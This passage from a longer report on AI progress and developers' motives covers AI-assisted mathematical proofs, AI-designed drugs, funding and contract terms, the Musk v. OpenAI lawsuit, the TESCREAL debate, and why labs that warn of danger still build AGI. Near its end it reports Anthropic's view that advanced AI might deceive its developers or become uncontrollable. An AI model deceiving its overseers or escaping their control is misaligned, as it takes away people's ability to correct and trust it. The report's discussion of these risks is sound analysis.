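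On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open problem in computer science, and an answer to an algebra question from the 1940s.

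Mathematicians could not check the manuscripts as fast as the model had written them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group did not endorse the findings. The group had also asked AI companies to disclose their prompts, and OpenAI published none. The backlog of unchecked manuscripts is very close to the queue at Narayanan and Kapoor's tollbooth, although a computer can at least test the logic of the results that have Lean versions.

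### Was the Riemann hypothesis proved?

There is now a proof of the hypothesis, and computers have checked it. Press reports from November 2026 conflict because they describe two events three months apart. Outlook India covered the earlier one, writing that the hypothesis was still unsolved and that Claude had only improved a related bound. Other reports announced the later proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. The function is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Even a bound of 100% would not prove the hypothesis,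 because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros would not change the percentage. Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, two of which developed the key ideas. The result combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000, much as Swanson had connected two sets of medical papers. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude helped another employee write the proof in Lean.

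On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had developed with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics, certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed four things:

1. Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly.
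2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not an easier one. Two separate tools made the comparison.
4. Each step is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others in different programming languages.

Sutherland also found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. The proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs shared an error.

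Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. By early December no journal had published a complete account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment on the proof to Bloomberg's reporters, according to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, and its own account, the August page, still describes an earlier and smaller result.

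The work took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. In a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

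The same report describes work that may show how soon the result would have come without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had spent almost 12 years on a different proof and released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, considers it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo says it is not fit to submit. If the proof holds up, AI may have brought the result forward by only a year or two. Otherwise the gain could be decades, since Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

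### Enzymes and drugs

There is less evidence from biology, and it is harder to interpret. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. As with Navier–Stokes, the disagreement makes it hard to tell how much the AI system contributed. If the Copenhagen group already had most of the answer, Claude may have saved weeks or months rather than years.

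Companies have used AI to design drugs for long enough that some of those drugs have trial results. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 drugs succeeded in the first phase, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works in patients, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small, but AI seems to have been better at designing safe molecules than at predicting what would help patients.

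Three drugs show how mixed the results were by the end of 2025:

- **Rentosertib**, for a disease that scars the lungs, came from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 people took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.
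- **REC-994** was an existing compound that Recursion's image-analysis software had picked out as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. The company dropped it in May 2025, when longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.
- **Zasocitinib**, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, came from Nimbus Therapeutics, which designed it with physics simulations and machine learning. Takeda, which bought the drug, reported in December 2025 that it had met its goals in two large final-stage trials.

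Insilico said it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, which is fast. Trials of that drug, rentosertib, then took several years, and the largest ones were still to come. Zasocitinib's final trials alone took about two years. These timings fit the example of the ten-year programme, in which much faster design work shortens the total only a little.

In a November 2026 opinion piece for Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute asked what diseases AI had cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. It is too early to test Amodei's forecast this way, because his 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Thayer also wants the government to direct AI developers' computers towards curing cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and suggests that the bottleneck in biomedicine may now be computation rather than ideas. The drug trials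 point to a different bottleneck. A new cancer drug usually spends longer in human trials than the little more than two years left in Trump's term.

### Why mathematics may not predict biology

A proof can be checked from its text alone. The proof checker Lean took about a day to check the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines no human could read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this strict, old-fashioned software with language models, which work by statistics and can make things up. A language model can try proofs that may be wrong, because the checker will catch its mistakes.

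No program can determine from a drug's description whether it will work, because that depends on facts about the body that nobody has measured. If Claude's 650 failed ideas had been for treatments that each needed a three-month experiment on mice, one laboratory testing them in turn would have taken more than 160 years. Using 650 laboratories would have cut the time to three months, at enormous cost, and the results would still have been less certain than a proof, since a treatment that works in mice often fails in people.

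Once biologists have collected enough data, AI systems can check their predictions against it. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. Progress can be very fast when such a dataset exists, but building one takes years, which is one of the limits Amodei lists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He includes AI research, whose experiments run on computers but can still be slow and expensive, which places it somewhere between mathematics and biology. OpenAI also compares AI research with mathematics in a post about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics quite suddenly, once the logarithm of their perplexity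 had fallen to about 0.76, from about 0.91 for GPT-4. The company thinks a similar rush of discoveries about training AI models is conceivable as soon as 2027, though it acknowledges that this field relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

Mathematics also has a slow stage, which comes after the proof. The Riemann proof took six weeks to find and a day to check, but mathematicians may need years to learn from it. Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof, and Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release it in that state. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were only ever a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding.

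### Wang's claim about the remaining gaps

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a much broader conclusion from the proof. In a 22 November post quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he called the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have devised. He argued that AI models are now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field, and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Plumbing here means the technical work of connecting models to tools and data. He expects AI to become the largest contributor to progress in nearly every field.

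Wang assumes that problems lie on one scale of difficulty, so a system that can solve the hardest can solve the rest. He writes, for example, that AI research demands much less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof and a research programme are difficult in different ways. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is also weak evidence of what AI can do alone, because an expert chose the approach.

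Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a similar leap in early September, when he said that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields within 12 months. He reasoned that much of science combines engineering and mathematics. He left out experiments, which Wang includes.

Wang is probably right that experiments and know-how now hold back many fields more than reasoning does. The drug results support this, and Narayanan and Kapoor said much the same about science before the proof, though they disagree with him about how quickly those gaps will close. Experiments take up six years of the ten-year drug programme, and even a model of unlimited intelligence would still need those six years unless it found a better way to run the trials.

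If these fields no longer lack intelligence, more intelligent models should help them less than building laboratories, collecting data and running trials. Wang could answer that a more intelligent system would design better experiments, but then intelligence would still be one of the things these fields lack. He does not recommend laboratories over larger models, but in a follow-up post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he endorses Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than for recursive self-improvement.

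## What do money, ideology and personal ambition explain?

People earn far more by doing ordinary work than by making discoveries. Mechanize, the company that Erdil and Barnett helped found, put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year when it launched in April 2025, and called the potential market "absurdly large". A firm whose system could do most mental work would compete for part of nearly every payroll, while a firm that makes accounting software competes only for what businesses spend on such software.

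The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning they project recent sales over a full year. Axios reported OpenAI's figure in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Reuters reported Anthropic's in August, citing a single source. The Financial Times compiled the spending plans after the companies' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

| | Amount a year | Share of world wages |
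|---|---|---|
| World wages | about $60 trillion | 100% |
| Planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $725 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI's revenue, September 2026 | near $70 billion | 0.12% |
| Anthropic's revenue, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | 0.11% |

The four companies plan to spend more than five times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although some of their data centres will serve advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Spending on this scale makes more sense if AI can take over a large amount of paid work. If AI systems did a quarter of all paid work and their owners charged a tenth of the old wages, customers would save $13.5 trillion a year and the owners would collect $1.5 trillion, about twice Amazon's sales in 2025. The real market would be smaller at first, because much of the $60 trillion in wages is for physical work, which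 AGI could not do without robots.

An investor who thinks an attempt to build AGI will probably fail can still sensibly fund it. A 2% chance of earning $1 trillion a year is worth as much on average as a certain $20 billion a year.

But a system can be enormously valuable to the world and earn its developer little. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, points out that customers can easily switch chatbots. The makers of AI gadgets he asked all said they could switch with a click if their supplier raised its prices. He compares a developer to a railway company whose rivals open a faster line beside its track as soon as it is laid. If several companies had AGI, competition could push the price of AGI's work down towards the cost of computing, which Genewein and colleagues expect to keep falling.

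This weakens the financial case for merely having AGI and strengthens the case for staying ahead of everyone else who has it. It also helps explain why a company that wants money would not stop at the human level. The payroll argument requires only a system that can do existing jobs, but a developer that stopped there would lose its customers to one that kept improving its systems.

### AGI in the Microsoft contract

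Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI made AGI a legal term with financial consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019. OpenAI said then that it needed a lot of capital for computing power, and that building a product would change its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would not cover AGI.

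| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Charter's definition, with OpenAI as judge | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI that an independent expert panel verifies | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's exclusive rights |
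| April 2026 | None | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2023 test was whether a system was capable of earning $100 billion, so OpenAI could have met it before actually earning that much. The contract is secret, and it is unclear how this test fitted with OpenAI's power to declare AGI by itself. Fortune (2025) describes that power as a source of tension, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

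The October 2025 deal removed most of that danger for Microsoft. It gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, so an early verdict would still benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

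Six months later the two companies rewrote the terms again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI still described AGI as its goal after this change, so escaping Microsoft's claims can't be its main reason for pursuing AGI. But both companies readily changed the meaning of "AGI" when money depended on it.

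### A goal that attracts money and people

When an interviewer asked Altman in 2019 how OpenAI would make money, he said the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to generate a return for investors. OpenAI warned early backers to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and that nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Few start-ups could raise money on such terms, but OpenAI could because it was offering a capped share in something that might be worth more than any existing business.

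Safe Superintelligence promised to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, yet by April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. It had no revenue to justify that price, so they were paying for the goal and for the reputation of Sutskever, one of its co-founders.

The goal also helps to attract researchers. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that the company should become less open as it came closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Both men knew that OpenAI's public principle of openness was partly a way to recruit.

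Researchers respond to pay as well. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses to join its superintelligence effort, and that none of his best people had accepted. A Meta executive said Altman was exaggerating how common such offers were. Several OpenAI researchers did leave for Meta that summer, but Meta was also pursuing superintelligence, so their moves don't show how they weighed the mission against the money.

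Altman had thought about the appeal of a mission before OpenAI existed. In a 2013 blog post, he wrote that the most successful founders set out to create something "closer to a religion" and at some point find that a company is the easiest way to do it. The journalist Karen Hao quotes the post in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that companies like OpenAI first used "AGI" as shorthand for a kind of machine and later made it central to their marketing.

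### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit and of manipulating him into giving $38 million (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The case made public years of private messages, which are better evidence of motive than essays because they were not written for customers or investors.

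By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed that donations would not buy enough computing power, and they discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the post of chief executive. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them it was extremely important to him.

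They were also uneasy about Altman. In the same email they told him that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how AGI connected with his political goals. Two of the people who worked most closely with Altman could not tell what was driving him, so outsiders should be cautious about guessing.

Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the non-profit, because otherwise he would be funding their start-up and getting nothing in return. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018, after proposing that Tesla, his car company, take over OpenAI. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

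Brockman's private notes from 2017 are the most candid evidence of money as a motive. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he asked himself. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had quoted phrases out of context, and Brockman did also write about how to achieve the mission. But he had at least thought about becoming a billionaire while working for an organisation that had publicly said it did not seek profit.

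Control came up again in testimony about November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within five days. Sutskever, then a director, said in a deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His 52-page memo to the board accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

The trial took three weeks in the spring of 2026. If Musk had won, the court could have made OpenAI and Microsoft pay OpenAI's non-profit foundation up to $150 billion (Ruwitch, 2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. On 18 May the jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory (Fortune, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

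The claims failed because they were filed too late, so the court never decided whether the founders had created a charitable trust or broken it. The verdict therefore supports neither Musk's claim that Altman "stole a charity" nor the claim by OpenAI's lawyers that the suit was "a case of sour grapes", both quoted by Semafor. The documents do show that everyone involved wanted money for computers and that they quarrelled mostly about who would be in charge.

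### From the extropians to the founders

Some founders wanted superintelligence long before anyone could expect to profit from it. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and ordinary human intelligence. In the late 1980s and 1990s, a small Californian movement called extropianism added hopes of settling space and creating new kinds of mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both took part in its email discussions. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about superintelligent AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless researchers first learned to control it, and the institute changed its purpose.

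Several links between this movement and the developers are on record:

- **DeepMind:** Legg and Hassabis spoke at the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, where they met Peter Thiel, an investor who was also one of the institute's donors. His fund became one of DeepMind's first backers.
- **OpenAI:** Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company, as Religion News Service (2026) reports. Altman has also invested heavily in research on longer life. He expects people to merge with machines, and wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants."
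- **Anthropic:** Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long paid for research on AI risk, led its first large funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, led the next one before his conviction for fraud. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

These links explain a good deal about the early years. When most AI researchers found DeepMind's goal embarrassing, the company found investors among people who already believed in that goal. But AI companies do not necessarily do what the people who influenced them want. Yudkowsky helped to inspire their work and now wants governments to stop it.

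### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much stronger claim. In a 2024 paper they group seven outlooks under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI fairly soon), cosmism (close to extropianism), rationalism (Yudkowsky's community, devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence they used: the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Their argument runs like this:

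1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.
2. Transhumanism grew out of that movement, and later hoped to improve people within a single generation through technology.
3. The other outlooks in the bundle grew from transhumanism or share many of its members, its interest in IQ, and its belief in a coming paradise or apocalypse.
4. Rich people who hold these views have given tens of billions of dollars to related causes, and their money and ideas launched the race to build AGI.

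Solid evidence supports part of this. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres claim only that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and they accept that many people who work on it don't hold those views.

Brennan replied with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research halted and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it sped up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem very alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists,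 for example, worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism.

The philosopher Seth Lazar called the argument highly polemical and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Two writers on the left, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, called the argument a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies that contradict each other.

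Lazar's objection is the most damaging to the fourth step. Turing, Good and Minsky all expected thinking machines decades before the extropians met. An ideology that includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky also can't explain why a developer builds AGI instead of campaigning against it. The explanation is also weaker for companies far from California. DeepSeek and Zhipu have stated the same goal, but nobody has documented comparable ties between their founders and these movements. The ideas help explain who started the race and what its leaders expect from it, but they explain much less about why so many companies have joined since.

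Anthropic is the closest fit, and Torres told Religion News Service that "it's essentially an EA company". Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism. Her denial is weak evidence, since people can reject a label after a scandal and keep the beliefs. But many effective altruists think nobody should build AGI, so even a company full of them would need some further reason to build it.

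### Curiosity and the wish to be first

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave a simpler reason in 2015, when he was working at Google. He had just said that he expected governments to misuse AI, and Bostrom asked why he carried on. According to The New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Admitting this made him look worse, which is a good reason to believe him.

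Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, also gave curiosity as a motive. He told the Chinese publication Waves in 2023 that basic research gives a poor return and that anyone looking for a commercial reason might not find one. He could easily have said this without meaning it, but his fund was paying for the research at the time.

Several founders have wanted more than to satisfy their curiosity, which someone else could do by making the discovery and publishing it. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk a laboratory whose mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. In the summer of 2026 he said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived, adding, "I've been waiting for this my whole life", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

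OpenAI's race against its rivals to solve the Navier–Stokes problem is a recent example of the same wish to be first. A company that wanted only to know the answer could have waited a few months, but OpenAI reportedly spent more than the prize money on the effort. The publicity may have been worth the difference, so the motive was not necessarily vanity.

Hao found a similar pattern when she reported from inside OpenAI in 2019. Her 2020 article in MIT Technology Review described an organisation whose need for money and determination to stay ahead had worn away its early openness. According to her book, Altman told his staff it was fair to say the article had identified "a disconnect between the perception of OpenAI and its reality". She compares the AI companies to empires, which took land and labour and justified it as a civilising mission. She also observes that the description of AGI changes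 with the audience. Altman presents it to politicians as a cure for cancer, while for consumers it is a superb assistant and for Microsoft a source of $100 billion.

OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao's book. Altman wrote in 2025 that the company had taken part in only two books about it, both by other writers, and complained that some people were intent on "twisting things", but he did not address any particular finding. Hao's reporting includes evidence that the belief in AGI was sincere, even if there were other motives. She writes that in 2023 Sutskever told a group of researchers they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, apparently to protect them from governments that would want it.

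### AGI as a story that serves its tellers

Some critics think AGI is mainly a story that brings its tellers money and power, so asking what founders believe misses the point. Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of the term mostly suit the finances of whoever is using it, or the mystique of a fringe belief. They say talk of AGI makes a program that predicts words seem able to fill gaps in social services or solve climate change, and gives leaders an excuse to neglect slower remedies. They add that it has helped justify both public support for data centres and a proposal in the US House of Representatives to block state AI laws for ten years.

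O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* concentrates on claims of inevitability. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." Researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the twentieth century. He argues that a date that far off is conveniently near enough to justify huge investments but distant enough to put off any reckoning. In his account, founders benefit from fear as well as hope, because warning that AGI could end humanity makes them seem like the responsible people who must build it.

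Doctorow suspects that alarm about superintelligence has a more specific purpose, which is to persuade the US government to let the large developers agree to stop competing and to shut out Chinese models. Such a pact would free the developers from their expensive race, but without the government's help it would break antitrust law and leave the market to cheaper Chinese models. He published this six days after Amodei had called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work. That call fits his suspicion, but someone who was really worried would also make it.

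O'Sullivan's best case study is Altman's dismissal in 2023. OpenAI had set up its board to put humanity ahead of investors, but when the board dismissed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The dismissal also endangered an upcoming sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The outcome shows that money was stronger than the board, but some people may still have meant what they said about humanity. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, and the board opposed its own staff and its largest investor.

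Other conduct is even harder to explain as salesmanship:

- Legg and Goertzel worked on AGI when it was bad for a career and attracted almost no investors.
- The founders of OpenAI wrote about AGI in private much as they did in public. Brockman and Sutskever warned Musk of an "AGI dictatorship" in an email they had no reason to think anyone else would read.
- Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI and did the work because he loved it. He has investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, so he isn't disinterested, but someone who mainly wanted money would have taken a stake.
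- Developers have given precise and early dates. OpenAI expects AI to do a significant part of its research by March 2028, which outsiders will soon be able to check. A vaguer promise would be safer for a company with nothing behind it.
- OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted valuable work in 2026 over safety concerns.

All of this counts against the claim that the founders' story is a pretence, but it does not refute the critics' weaker claim about the story's effects. A founder's story can draw money away from other research and weaken the case for regulation even if the founder is sincere.

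### How to tell the motives apart

Building AGI takes enormous numbers of computers, so an idealist, a curious scientist and a profiteer would all seek revenue, court investors and hire aggressively. Much of the conduct that people cite as evidence of greed therefore proves little about motive. In 2018, Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders that the work needed billions of dollars a year immediately, while still describing it as a project for humanity.

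The motives come apart only where they recommend different actions:

| Situation | Someone who wants money | Someone who wants AGI to benefit humanity | Someone who wants to be first | Someone who is curious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful rival is about to succeed | Competes, or buys a share | Helps the rival | Races harder | Asks to see the results |
| A narrow product would earn more than general research | Builds the product | Carries on, using the income | Carries on | Carries on |
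| Competition will wipe out the profits from AGI | Leaves | Carries on | Carries on until somebody wins | Carries on |
| Shared control would make AGI safer | Agrees if the price is right | Agrees | Refuses | Doesn't much mind |

OpenAI's founders faced something like the last situation in 2017, and their talks collapsed over control. That suggests ambition, but each side said it feared what the other would do with AGI. Someone who cared only about humanity might have fought just as hard. OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a careful rival would be the clearest test, but nobody has had occasion to invoke it. The second and third situations have hardly arisen for the leading developers, because general models have been the profitable ones to sell and investors have kept paying. As long as that lasts, the desire for money will lead developers to the same choices as the other motives.

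Finding the developers' motive would still not show whether they are right about AI. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also worked out the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, which researchers everywhere rely on because they work. If transhumanism has roots in eugenics, that is a reason to look closely at what transhumanists value, but it is not evidence about whether a machine can do a lawyer's job.

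A speaker's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and a company then announces that it is. If the company would say so 95% of the time when AGI was near and 90% of the time when it was not, because the announcement pleases investors either way, the outsider's estimate should rise only to about 21%. If a company with nothing to gain would also say so 95% of the time when AGI was near, but only 10% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to about 70%. The announcement doesn't change how close AGI is in either case, so an outsider who distrusts the speaker has to look at what the systems can do.

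## Why do people who call the technology dangerous build it?

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable systems. The usual justification has four steps:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whether or not careful people take part.
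2. How dangerous it is will depend on who builds it and how.
3. Research on making AI safe needs the most capable models, which only the leading developers have.
4. So careful people should be among the leading developers.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, so how people build AI matters as well as whether they do. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

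The conclusion also assumes that a careful developer's caution reduces the danger more than its entry into the field increases it. The newcomer is an extra competitor, and the others may hurry because of it.

### From Google to Safe Superintelligence

Before OpenAI existed, Altman was already arguing that somebody would build AGI. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation." The exchange, part of the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

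Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He has also said that Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed his worries about AI and called him a speciesist for favouring humans over machines.

Altman did not explain in his first email why a new laboratory would be more careful than Google. He gave part of an explanation in November 2015, when he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails published by OpenAI. OpenAI was competing with Google almost from the start. Around the time of OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at the new laboratory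 "to try to kill it".

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains the fullest argument that safety research needs the most capable models:

- The most serious problems, such as a system that deceives its developers, may appear only when AI is close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.
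- Researchers need to see how these methods perform as models grow, because they will have to work on future models.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

Anthropic admitted that safety research on powerful models creates a difficult trade-off, because the research could speed up the release of dangerous ones. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. It began offering Claude to users once publicly available models had come closer to matching it.

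The same essay describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control a system more capable than people. Anthropic says it would then sound the alarm and try to help prevent such systems from being built. But it warns that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A developer following this plan could therefore build an uncontrollable system before discovering that it should have stopped.

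In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak finds it unpersuasive because it leaves out incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, and he thinks a claim that they will resist that incentive needs a much longer defence. He also objects that the essay leaves out how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

Safe Superintelligence tried to remove the commercial incentive. Sutskever announced the company with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In their founding statement, they promised no "product cycles" and a business model that protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. But they also plan to make their systems more capable "as fast as possible", on condition that safety stays ahead. The company does not explain how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if a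 rival were about to build superintelligence first.

### When does joining reduce the danger?

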